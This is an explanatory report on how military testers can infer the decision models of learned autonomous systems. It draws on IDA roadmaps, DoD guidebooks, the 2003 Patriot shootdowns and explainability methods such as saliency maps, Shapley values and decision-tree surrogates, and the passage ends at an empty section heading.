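# Inferring the Performance of Learned Military Systems from Their Decision Models

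## What a decision model is and why testers want one

A decision model describes which information a system uses to choose and how that information changes its choices. Military testers want one for machines that act on their own assessment of a situation, such as a vehicle that steers itself or a sensor that picks out targets, because nobody can test such a machine in every situation it will meet. With a correct decision model, testers can work out how the machine will behave in conditions they never tried, and commanders can then judge where to use it. But many of these machines now learn their behaviour from data, and even their designers often cannot state the model.

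### How a test supports a claim about untested conditions

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a roadmap from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, describes the aim of military testing as conditional: to find out where a system performs better and where it performs worse. A test seldom aims for a simple pass or fail. Developers need to know these differences in performance to locate flaws. Users need to know them even more, so that they can judge when to rely on the system.

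Testers plan a test in four steps. First they identify the system's use cases, which are the tasks it has to do. Then they identify the outcomes that count as doing those tasks well. Next they list the test factors, which are the conditions likely to change those outcomes, such as range, light or background. Finally they pick test points, each a combination of factor values at which they will try the system.

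In a hypothetical test, a drone's camera system recognises trucks in 95 of 100 trials at one kilometre and in 75 of 100 at three. A tester with no trials at two kilometres would expect about 85 by drawing a line between the measured points, which is interpolation. Extending the line to four kilometres, where it gives 65, is extrapolation, which is riskier because there is no measurement at a longer range. Design of experiments, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing test points, makes this kind of reasoning rigorous. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the method relies on the assumptions that the response is continuous between test points and that the scatter of results at those points bounds the error between them.

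Testing every combination of conditions would avoid the assumptions, but it would take too long. Ten factors at five levels each give 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. At ten minutes a trial, one test range running day and night would need about 186 years to try each combination once, and an eleventh factor would multiply that by five. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists ten factors for weather alone, from humidity to sun angle, and also covers terrain, clutter, the adversary and friendly forces. It estimates the total at billions to trillions of combinations.

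So testers always sample, and someone has to argue that the sample represents the rest. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, treat that argument as the central problem. They divide the case for accepting a system into claims, evidence, and the argument that connects the two. After reviewing 240 documented test practices, they conclude that the connecting argument is the part that fails when the system is an AI agent, one that pursues a goal through many steps with tools and a memory. They reasoned about the methods and the properties of agents and ran no trials, so they identify a gap in the logic but not how often it leads to a wrong prediction.

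### Why the method works for an aircraft

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and other conditions in which it can fly safely. Engineers know from aerodynamics which factors determine how the aircraft behaves and roughly where the edges of the envelope are. Test pilots therefore fly near the edges, and engineers infer from those flights that the aircraft is safe inside the envelope and would fail outside it. They can do this without testing every condition or crashing an aircraft.

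Testers also know from physics that an aircraft's performance can change abruptly near Mach 1, the speed of sound. A straight line drawn across that region would mislead, so they put extra test points there. For most machine learning, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, no physical or empirical theory predicts where such abrupt changes will occur. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the department's office responsible for developmental testing, explains that this makes it hard to describe the performance envelope that interpolation and extrapolation require.

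Porter and colleagues describe more exactly how testing a learned system differs from testing an aircraft. In an aircraft test, the uncertainty is in the measurement, because instruments are imprecise, crews fly the profile a little differently each time, and some influences go unrecorded. Testers are still confident that factors such as airspeed affect the result. With a learned system, they lack that confidence. They can vary range and light and still not know whether the system's choices depend on those factors or on something else that happened to change with them. Repeated trials reduce measurement error but don't correct a mistake about causes, and the usual confidence intervals don't account for such a mistake.

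The guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of a vision component that seems to recognise stop signs but might trigger a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Testers who varied distance, angle and weather would get a performance curve for stop signs but no warning that a red awning could also trigger a stop.

### The landmine and the sentinel

Porter and colleagues define a decision as any selection among alternatives that depends on information from the environment. The term does not imply awareness, and even a pressure landmine makes decisions in this sense. Its whole decision model is that it detonates when something heavy enough presses on it. Anyone can infer from this, without a trial, that the mine will not distinguish a soldier from a farmer and that darkness will not affect it, so armies do not need a research programme to test the mine or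 work out how to use it.

Porter and colleagues observe that a sentinel robot, built to shoot any enemy who comes too close, has a task not fundamentally different from the mine's. But nobody can say offhand how the robot performs it. Its decision model consists of the answers to questions such as how it recognizes an enemy, which might be by a uniform, a rifle or a way of moving, and how it establishes that someone is close. If it treats anyone holding something long and thin as an enemy, it might shoot a man with a shovel and overlook an enemy with a pistol. The better testers understand a system, the fewer measurements they need. Once they know the robot's decision model, they can predict what it will do in many situations they have not staged. Until then, they have to test each new situation.

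The system's choice is d = g(u), where u is the information the system actually uses and g is how that information determines the choice. A decision model is a claim about both u and g. Testers vary a set of factors x, and their results carry over from tested to untested conditions if x contains u, or if x and u are related in the same way in both sets of conditions. Everyone knows that u is pressure for the landmine, but testers have to find out what u is for the sentinel.

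A decision model is a description of the system, separate from its software. A neural network's weights completely determine its choices, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing about which features of the scene matter. Porter and colleagues adopt the statistician George Box's standard that a model need not be complete, only useful for prediction. They expect different people to need different models. For example, a tester interpolating between results wants more detail than a soldier deciding on the spot whether to switch the machine on.

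People already rely on decision models of one another, which they call common sense. *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019) uses walking as an example. Anyone who is at least eighteen can presumably walk on sand, snow and asphalt, because we assume that person has a general method of walking. We cannot assume the same of a machine just because it walks well on asphalt. Knowledge of aerodynamics also carries over from one aircraft to the next, whereas two learned systems that do the same job may use quite different information.

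### The vehicle that drives off a cliff

In many parts of the world, the ground rises at the edge of a road, at a kerb, pavement or earth bank. Porter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose developers train and test it in such places. The car may learn to detect road edges by this rise, and it will then appear to detect them perfectly. But it will drive off a road that runs along a cliff, because the ground does not rise at the cliff edge.

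The road's edge and the rise in the ground are confounded cues, which means they occur together in the test data, so behaviour there does not show which of them the system uses. One tester may believe that the car detects the end of the road surface, and another that it detects rising ground. Both testers predict the same behaviour at every kerb, so testing more kerbs would not show who is right. Testing the car on a ramp laid across the middle of the road would, because only a car that relies on rising ground would treat the ramp as an edge.

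The car did at the cliff what it had done at every kerb, and the testers' model of it failed. Porter and colleagues therefore disagree with the many testers who would call the fall a discontinuity. A discontinuity is a sudden change in the system's behaviour at some point in its operational space (the whole range of situations it is expected to meet in use). Contrary to habit, they advise testers to look for any behaviour that contradicts their predictions, good or bad. A commander can plan around a predictable weakness, but good performance that nobody could have predicted damages confidence in the next prediction as much as a failure does.

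That account is persuasive for the car, but it may not fit every learned system. The Defense Department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes models in which a very small change of input produces a sharply different output, with pockets of unacceptable performance scattered throughout the space instead of lying at its edges. Such a network is still consistent, because it applies one fixed function everywhere, but that function may be too jagged to predict from any short description. The cliff is an easier case, because a single sentence captures what the car had learned. How useful decision models are to testers depends on how many real systems resemble the car. The mine, the sentinel and the cliff are illustrations and are not based on trial results.

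### Rules, learning and modules

How hard a decision model is to obtain depends first on where the system's behaviour came from. In a rule-based system, a person can read the explicit rules that determine its choices. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems calls this procedural AI and treats it, for testing purposes, as "just software". In a learned system, the behaviour comes from training on data, usually in a neural network, and no designer writes it out. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, makes the same distinction between hand-coded logic and logic derived from patterns in training data, and warns that learned logic often depends on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) compares the output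 of a learned system to a hunch, because there are no steps of reasoning to trace.

Even when each rule is easy to read, a rule set can be too large for anyone to check that it covers the operational space. Some autonomy is simple enough to raise no new problem. Anti-lock brakes, for example, act when the reading from one well-understood sensor crosses a threshold.

Architecture matters as well. A designer can build a single network that turns all the inputs directly into a final choice, or a chain of modules, each feeding its output to the next. Porter and colleagues sketch a chain for recognising objects: one module turns pixels into edges, another turns edges into corners, and further modules assemble shapes and then name the object. Each module may be an opaque neural network, but its output has a meaning that people can check. Testers therefore know what information reaches each stage,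 even if they cannot say how the stage transforms it. Porter and colleagues treat both distinctions as matters of degree, and real systems mix them. They also see a conflict of interest between testers and developers, because the designs that are easiest to test tend to be harder to optimise.

### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning goes back to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, IDA, June 2018), which argued that mission results alone could never establish that a machine's decisions were dependable. There are too many possible combinations of inputs, memory and mission to test, and statistical sampling does not solve this because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in use. Testers would therefore have to examine how the machine perceives, reasons and selects an action. The paper's example was the self-driving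 Uber car that had recently killed a pedestrian. The car might have mistaken her for a harmless object, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or recognised the danger and left the braking to the safety driver. These were guesses made before investigators had finished, but each calls for a different repair and implies different future behaviour. In September 2018 Haugh, Sparrow and Tate listed prediction among four reasons for wanting explanations of a machine's behaviour, alongside diagnosing faults, setting limits for tactics and earning the operators' trust.

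In May 2020, Porter and colleagues turned this into a procedure called OVVA, which stands for obtain, verify, validate and accredit a decision model. Testers first obtain a candidate model by reading the system's design or, if the design can't be read, by experiment. Before going further, they ask whether a system that decides in this way could succeed at its job. For example, a car that finds the road's edge by its painted lines will fail on gravel, so testers can send it back to its developers at once. To verify the model, testers derive predictions from it and try to refute them against the system's actual behaviour. To validate it, they repeat the attempt under realistic conditions, moving between simulation and live trials as the risk allows. When a prediction fails, they revise the model and repeat the process. Accreditation is the formal acceptance of the model for a stated use. Testers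 run the ordinary performance test, with its factors and test points, only after accreditation, because they then have grounds for thinking that the factors they vary are the ones the system responds to.

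## Listing a system's decisions and reading the model from its design

A decision model has to cover the choices a system makes, so testers start by listing them. Porter and colleagues recommend using hierarchical task analysis to break each mission into tasks and sub-tasks, then marking those in which the machine chooses among alternatives on its own. Testing then focuses mainly on those tasks. The breakdown should be most detailed early in development and can be coarser once the system is mature.

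A machine that clears minefields has to pick a path through the field, identify whether each object it meets is a mine, and disarm the mines. Once an operator has ordered the clearance, the machine might choose the path and identify objects on its own but wait for a person before disarming anything, because it can't judge what an explosion would damage. A tester couldn't learn from the label "partially autonomous" which of the machine's choices to examine. Porter and colleagues therefore assign autonomy to tasks rather than to whole systems. They also base the list of decisions on what the machine is able to do rather than on what the current plan for its use permits, because nobody knows before testing how much independence it should have.

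Broad labels such as "AI" have failed in practice. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI. None responded, although the centre's own count was several hundred. Porter and colleagues concede that budgets or politics may have played a part. Still, a programme manager can dispute whether a product is "AI" far more easily than whether it decides which objects are mines.

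### Three kinds of decision

Porter and colleagues sort the choices using a theory of problem solving that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972. In this theory, a problem-solver has a goal, forms a picture of the current situation, picks an action that should bring it closer to the goal, and repeats. A system has executive autonomy for a task if it sets its own goals, sub-goals or constraints, such as which strip of ground to clear next. It has perceptual autonomy if it interprets the situation, for instance by deciding that a buried object is a mine. It has procedural autonomy if it picks the next action, such as turning its wheels to stay on the chosen strip.

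Each kind of decision needs its own measure of success. For procedural decisions, testers can usually measure whether the system reached its goal, as they already do when they check that an autopilot holds its altitude. For perceptual decisions, they need to know the truth, which on a test range would mean the position and identity of every buried object. Executive decisions are harder to judge, because a mission can fail even if the system chose its goal well, or succeed even if it chose poorly. Porter and colleagues suggest measuring progress along the way. In American football, for example, the yards gained on a play are better evidence about that play than the final score.

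The sorting also affects how far testers can divide up their work. If a system sets sub-goals, testers can check separately whether each one made sense and whether the system reached it. A system that learned from a single signal, such as winning a video game, may choose only from moment to moment, in which case testers have to run whole games. A mistaken identification can be as deadly as a badly chosen goal, so the three kinds are not a ranking by risk.

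### What should change each choice, and what makes it hard

For every choice on the list, testers write down the information that should change it and the conditions that make it hard for the system. Porter and colleagues want experts on the task to supply the information and experts on the system to supply the conditions. The table applies their rule to a hypothetical mine-clearing machine.

| Task | Kind of decision | Information that should change the choice | Conditions that make it hard |
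|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a path to clear | Executive (which strip comes next) and procedural (how to steer along it) | Where troops need to pass, slope, obstacles, ground already cleared | Loss of satellite positioning, tall grass over obstacles |
| Identify each object | Perceptual | Shape, size, material, disturbed soil | Scrap metal, wet soil, plastic mines with little metal |
| Disarm a mine | None: a person decides | Type of fuse, people and buildings nearby | Damaged or booby-trapped mines |

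The information column lists what a good mine clearer would use, which is what u ought to contain in the decision model d = g(u). Testers still have to find out what u actually contains for the machine at hand. A mismatch is not always a fault. Porter and colleagues see value in letting a system pick up regularities that people don't consciously notice, as long as testers can show that it also handles the information on which safety, ethics and performance depend.

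The column of hard conditions stays provisional longer because testers cannot finish it until they know what the machine relies on. Wet soil, for example, weakens the signal of a ground-penetrating radar but has little effect on a magnetic sensor. Testers will discover some entries only through experiments.

Testers can easily leave out skills that people have without special training. In a driving test, a brief eye examination is enough because examiners can assume that a sixteen-year-old's perception works and that she wants to stay alive, but they can't assume either of a self-driving car. Porter and colleagues advise testers to look at how people qualify for the same job, find what examiners take for granted, and test the machine on it explicitly. For mine clearing, these tests might cover recognising the same object from two sides or remembering which ground is already clear.

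### Two scales that determine the method

How testers obtain the model depends on how readable the system's processing is and how modular its structure is. Processing ranges from readable to unreadable (symbolic to sub-symbolic, in Porter and colleagues' terms), and structure ranges from a chain of modules to a single block. Readability and modularity tend to go together, because large neural networks are often single blocks and rule-based software is usually modular.

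Testers can read a system's decision model from its code and design documents if the system is readable and modular. They learn little from the documents if the system is a single unreadable block, so they have to infer the model from the system's responses to large numbers of realistic inputs. Many systems lie in between, such as a chain of neural networks that pass readable results to one another. For these, testers read the flow of information from the design and use experiments to check what each network does with it.

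Testers may need several methods for one machine. A mine clearer might identify objects with a single network and choose its path by written rules. Testers would then experiment on the network and read the rules. Porter and colleagues expect reading the design will rarely be enough alone. Purely rule-based systems typically perform worse than learned ones on the specific tasks developers now build for, so most new systems contain at least some learned parts.

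### Reading the model from rules

In a rule-based system, the rules show which information leads to which choice, and the connections between modules show where that information comes from. Suppose a mine clearer's software marks an object as a mine if the metal detector's signal exceeds a threshold and the object is less than 40 centimetres wide. The tester notes both quantities and traces each to its source. The signal comes straight from the detector, but the width comes from another module, which measures objects from above and assumes they lie flat. The decision model therefore includes the signal's strength, the apparent width and, less obviously, the angle at which the object lies.

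An analyst can predict some of the machine's errors without a trial. The machine will miss a plastic mine that contains almost no metal, by day and by night. Even without a rule about steel plates, it will also mark a large steel plate standing on edge as a mine, because the plate looks narrow from above.

A tester who can read a system's rules can work out its response to any situation, but must first think of that situation. According to Porter and colleagues, rule-based projects often struggle because the large sets of rules their designers wrote for particular scenarios do not carry over to others. They recommend using automated tools to run the rules through many simulated situations early. One such tool is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, developed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Tate (2019) explains in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* that the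 tool fits a statistical model to simulation results, finds regions where performance changes steeply, and puts extra test points there.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the computer looked for a certain flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal (IFF, or "identification friend or foe"). The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather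 than on the specific threat from Iraq.

In simplified form, the rule classified a track as an anti-radiation missile if it flew like any known missile of that type and returned no IFF reply. The published summary does not give exact thresholds. The Tornado matched the flight profile when it began its descent to the airfield. It gave no reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the Defense Department news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

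Anyone who had the rule could have worked out that it might classify a friendly jet descending with a dead transponder as a missile. There had been warnings about both the identification system and the classification. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, noted that the encrypted IFF system had already performed poorly in many training exercises. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed two decades of assessments for the Army Research Laboratory and found that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Later software did not fully correct this, and the test findings did not reach operator training or tactics.

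Hawley found that people had assumed the operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody had ever tested this. It was a poor assumption because the operators had the wrong decision model. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and they still believed that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had about a minute to act according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley.

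In a second incident, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile, bringing the number of dead to three. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

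Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, and at that rate a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing even one. The figure is rough, since not all the flights passed near a battery, but testers probably could not rely on meeting such a case by chance. They were more likely to find it by reading the rule and asking what would happen if the IFF failed during a descent. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent in a postwar operational test of upgraded software.

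### Testing a chain of learned modules

For chains of learned modules, Porter and colleagues propose a method that they call cascading compositional verification. Suppose a mine clearer uses four neural networks in a row. Network A turns sensor readings into outlines, B turns outlines into solid shapes, C names each object from its shape, and D chooses a route. Testers would proceed as follows:

1. They establish from the design what information enters and leaves each network.
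2. They test each network alone by injecting artificial inputs. For example, they give C shapes of every relevant size and angle and compare its answers with the correct names.
3. They build the chain from the front. They feed sensor readings into A and B together, then into A, B and C, and finally into all four.
4. They also build it from the back. They feed shapes into C and D together, then outlines into B, C and D, until they again reach the full chain.

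For n modules this makes 3n − 3 arrangements: n single modules and n − 1 longer chains from each end, minus one because the full chain appears twice. Four modules need 9 arrangements and ten need 27. The number of arrangements is manageable, although each one needs many inputs. Testers can easily produce artificial inputs for a module like C, because they know it takes shapes and can generate them across the whole range. For a single-block network, they would have to produce realistic sensor data for entire scenes.

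Building from the front shows what each network receives from the ones before it. Testers can also build from the back to see how much an error affects the final action. For example, they can feed C and D a shape with a piece missing and see whether the machine still keeps clear of the object.

Ordinary compositional verification stops after the second step and assumes that the whole will work if every part does, but the whole can fail even when each part passes its own test. Suppose that on wet sand, A produces outlines with small gaps that are still accurate enough to pass. B was tested only on unbroken outlines, and it turns the broken outline of a mine into two small shapes. C labels each one a stone, which is reasonable for shapes of that size, and the machine drives over the mine. Small errors can also add up along the chain.

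Porter and colleagues give further reasons for testing the parts together. Some systems contain feedback, so that a later module changes what an earlier one receives, as when a machine moves to get a better view. Others involve chance, or depend on behaviour that arises only when the modules interact. A new module that connects to just one other may still affect everything downstream. Testers therefore have to repeat some of the testing after an upgrade, and how much depends on the risk involved.

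The method narrows the search for the decision model but does not finish it. If C receives only shapes, it can't be relying on colour. It may still rely on some detail of shape that happened to coincide with mines in the training data, so testers may need to study that network separately. Porter and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy vision system. They let each programme decide how far to take the cascade, and they say the statistics for carrying uncertainty from one module to the next are not fully solved.

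### Rights to the software and data

Testers need access to the system to do any of this, and they often lack it. Porter and colleagues report that the programmes they had encountered refused to share information about how their systems made decisions. The programmes also would not let testers instrument the systems, because they wanted to protect their algorithms. So even when a developer could read its system's design, the testers could neither study it nor collect the data to infer a model.

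Porter and colleagues want the Department of Defense to own rights to the decision software and the data it generates. They admit that developers have reason to resist and that the department has historically failed to get these rights. But in their view the only alternatives are to test everything, which is impossible, or to accept an unknown risk. A buyer has the most bargaining power before signing the contract, so testers need to specify by then what access they require.

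It is not yet known how much testing such access would save. Freeman, Wach and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, hypothesise that testers need fewer trials if they have the learned model, fewer still if they also have the training data and algorithms, and even fewer with the engineering models of the whole system. If they are right, a buyer could weigh the price of the rights against the price of the trials. Their two pilot set-ups, which tracked football players in a video and vehicles filmed by drones, showed how to combine results from several phases of testing but did not measure a saving. An experiment that varies what the testers know remains future work.

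With the statistics they use, knowledge of a system's design could reduce the number of real trials needed. Before the trials, testers state the success rate p they expect and the number of trials N that this expectation counts as. After s successes and f failures, their estimate of the success rate is (pN + s) / (N + s + f). Suppose that knowledge of the design justifies an expectation of 90 per cent, counted as 20 trials. If 27 of 30 real trials then succeed, the testers can be as confident as if they had run 50 trials and seen 45 successes.

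But access to the design reduces the number of trials needed only if testers draw the right conclusions from it. Suppose they misread the design and the true rate is 70 per cent. If 21 of the 30 trials succeed, their estimate is (18 + 21) / 50, or 78 per cent, whereas the trials alone would have given 70 per cent.

### Recording what the system perceived and planned

Besides the design, testers need a record of what the system perceived, inferred, planned and did during each trial. Building this recording into the system is called cognitive instrumentation. If a mine clearer drives over a mine, it may have failed to detect the object, taken it for a stone, or recognised it and chosen a bad route. A broken steering motor could have the same result, but would be no evidence against the decision model. Tate argues that without such recording, diagnosis will be "slow at best and impossible at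 worst". He also argues that when a system behaves correctly, testers should care whether it did so for the right reasons, because the reasons carry over to situations that nobody tests.

The record must contain at least the inputs the system received and the action that followed. Human observers can't supply this, because a note such as "overcast, wet sand" covers many different sensor inputs, and the system may respond differently to two of them. Observers also can't see the intermediate steps. It is unclear which internal values are worth recording in a single-block network, but in a modular design the connections between modules are natural places to record. Testers can also inject inputs there, as the cascade of module tests requires, although an enemy might exploit the connections too.

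Porter and colleagues suggest recording many variables early in testing and fewer as understanding grows. Testers should be able to add variables later, for example after an accident. The volume of data can be very large and an enemy could learn from it, so they want a system's formal requirements to include secure transmission and storage from the start.

According to the Defense Department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, cognitive instrumentation can capture sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the pathways to its decisions, during testing and operation. Testers can use these records to distinguish a coding error from a poor algorithm, insufficient training data or a hardware fault. The guidebook also warns of high costs, added complexity and more data than analysts can easily handle. It calls the method "emerging",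 says resources for it are lacking, and refers readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of learned systems understandable. Tate had already listed instrumenting cognitive functions among the immediate research priorities in October 2019.

The guidebook is not entirely consistent about learned components. It says that instrumentation makes the internal workings of AI algorithms visible, but also that recording may not be enough to make AI components understandable, so testers may still need explainable-AI tools or other evaluations. The second claim seems better founded, because a recording can show that a network received an image of a mine and labelled the mine a stone, but not which feature of the image led to that label.

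## Recovering the decision model of a learned system

Testers have to experiment on a learned system's network to find out which feature of an image led to its choice. They can't read the network as they would read rules, because a computer-vision network may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems.

Researchers have developed four families of methods for recovering a decision model d = g(u): hiding parts of the input, dividing credit for the result among the cues, fitting a simpler model that imitates the network, and altering the network's internal signals. Some of these methods only suggest which information u the system uses. They do not identify the function g, and in controlled tests they often get u wrong.

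### Hiding parts of the input

A saliency map marks how much each part of one input affected the output. The simplest way to make one is to hide a part and run the network again. If f(x) is the network's score for the whole image and f(x \ S_j) is its score with part j hidden, the importance of that part is

e_j = f(x) − f(x \ S_j)

Suppose a network gives a buried disc a 0.90 probability of being a mine. The probability falls to 0.30 when testers hide the disc, but only to 0.85 when they hide the disturbed soil around it. Scoring each part by the drop in probability gives 0.60 for the disc and 0.05 for the soil. This test takes one run for each hidden part and requires no access to the network's interior.

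More elaborate versions need more runs. One method, RISE, hides random patterns of patches and averages the results. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) used 600 patterns for each image. They used 1,500 copies for another method, LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the network's scores for many altered copies of the input.

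Testers who have the network's weights can compute the gradient instead. It measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and computing it takes only one pass back through the network. But the gradient can be close to zero even for an important cue, because small changes hardly affect a score that is already near its limit. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

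When a grey patch is used to hide the disc, the network may react to the patch itself, because the patch does not look like ground without a disc. A saliency map shows where the important information is, but not what it is. If the map highlights a stop sign, the network might be responding only to the shade of red.

### Shapley values and two classifiers

Hiding one part at a time can miss cues that stand in for each other. If a network can recognise a tank by its turret or by its tracks, hiding either one changes little, and both look unimportant. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by considering every combination of cues. The value of cue i is

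φ_i = Σ over all S ⊆ N \ {i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of n cues, S is any group of cues that leaves out i, and v(S) is the network's output when only the cues in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the cues in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is the amount that cue i adds to the group. So φ_i is the average amount that cue i adds over all orderings. The φ_i of all the cues add up to the difference between the output with every cue and the output with none.

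Take two hypothetical vehicle classifiers, A and B, and two cues, the shape of a vehicle and the presence of a road.

| Cues present | Probability of "vehicle", A | Probability of "vehicle", B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and road | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shape alone | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Road alone | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Two cues can be added in only two orders. In classifier A, shape adds 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 if it comes first and 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. Road adds 0.65 if first and 0.35 if second, which averages 0.50. In classifier B, shape adds 0.05 if first and 0.75 if second, and road adds 0.15 and 0.85, so the Shapley values are again 0.40 and 0.50.

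The two classifiers have identical Shapley values but behave differently in ways that matter to a commander. If each reports a vehicle whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, A will find a truck parked in a field but will also report a vehicle on an empty road. B will not make that false report, but it will miss every truck that leaves the road.

This follows from the formula, which for two cues reduces to φ_shape = ½ [v(both) − v(neither) + v(shape) − v(road)]. The single-cue probabilities enter only through their difference. Any classifier that gives road alone 0.10 more than shape alone, and matches A in the other two rows, therefore has the same values, so attribution alone does not determine the prediction.

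Hiding one cue at a time would separate A from B, since removing the road lowers A's output by 0.35 and B's by 0.85. With three or more cues, that method also has gaps, because it never tests the removal of two cues at once. If testers already have a short list of cues, it is better to measure every combination. Ten cues give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can run quickly if testers can produce the images, but thirty give more than a billion. Methods such as SHAP therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations.

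Testers also have to decide what counts as the absence of a cue. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, explains that most of these methods, including SHAP, score an input relative to a chosen baseline. An image with "no road" might show grass, sand or a grey rectangle in the road's place, and the choice can change the scores.

### Fitting a decision tree to the network

A surrogate model gives testers a candidate for g as well as u. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an action. One question might be whether the nearest obstacle is less than two metres away. A person can follow a path through the tree to see which information led to the action.

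Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER for networks that have learned by trial and error to play a game or control a robot. It works as follows:

1. Run the network and record each situation it meets and the action it chooses.
2. Fit a tree to the record, with more weight on situations where a wrong action would be costly.
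3. Let the tree take control. It will make mistakes and reach situations that the network never met. Record what the network would have done in each.
4. Fit a new tree to the enlarged record, repeat many times, and keep the best tree.

The weight in the second step is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it takes action a first. The difference is how much reward the network would lose by taking the worst available action. In the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that scored perfectly, as the network did. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 96 per cent of the network's reward.

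Trees of that size are hard to use as decision models. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the rules behind a particular action, but that nobody can work through a deep tree in their head to explain its choices.

Bastani and colleagues also wanted a tree that they could verify and use in place of the network, whereas testers want a tree that describes a network that stays in service. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in trials, but a proof tool then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not have this flaw, so testers who relied on the tree would have wrongly predicted a failure. They could also have overlooked real flaws in the network.

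Testers therefore need to know a surrogate's fidelity, the share of situations in which it picks the same action as the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) measured fidelity for networks that steer teams of five to seven simulated drones. The drones capture targets on a grid and send each other coded messages. Decision trees fitted to 100,000 recorded choices agreed with the networks on 97.9 per cent of 20,000 new ones.

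The trees reached that figure only because Farooq and Iqbal supplied 50 ready-made features, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the raw readings of position, velocity and local sensing, fidelity was 78.2 per cent. A tree can describe a network only in terms of the features that testers give it. If the network relies on something else, the tree will use whichever listed feature correlates with it, and the resulting model may be wrong despite its high fidelity.

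Even 97.9 per cent agreement leaves about four disagreements per drone in a mission of 200 steps, and a single disagreement can lead to a different situation. The disagreements had little effect on the overall estimates here. Farooq and Iqbal calculated the risk of collisions and other safety measures from the trees, then simulated the original networks, and the results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. But the drones flew in the same simulated world throughout, and surrogates can be inaccurate in situations not covered by the data used to build them.

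A fidelity score is an average, so it can hide errors at the moments that matter. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man that matched its network 82.9 per cent of the time but still played badly. Another, for Road Runner, matched only 54.7 per cent of the time but played better than its network. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees earned much less than their networks on complex simulated movement tasks, but the tree for a lunar-landing game did much better than its network. An engineer looking for a controller would welcome a surrogate that outperforms its network, but a tester should reject it as a description of that network because it succeeds where the real system fails.

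### Reading and altering a network's internal signals

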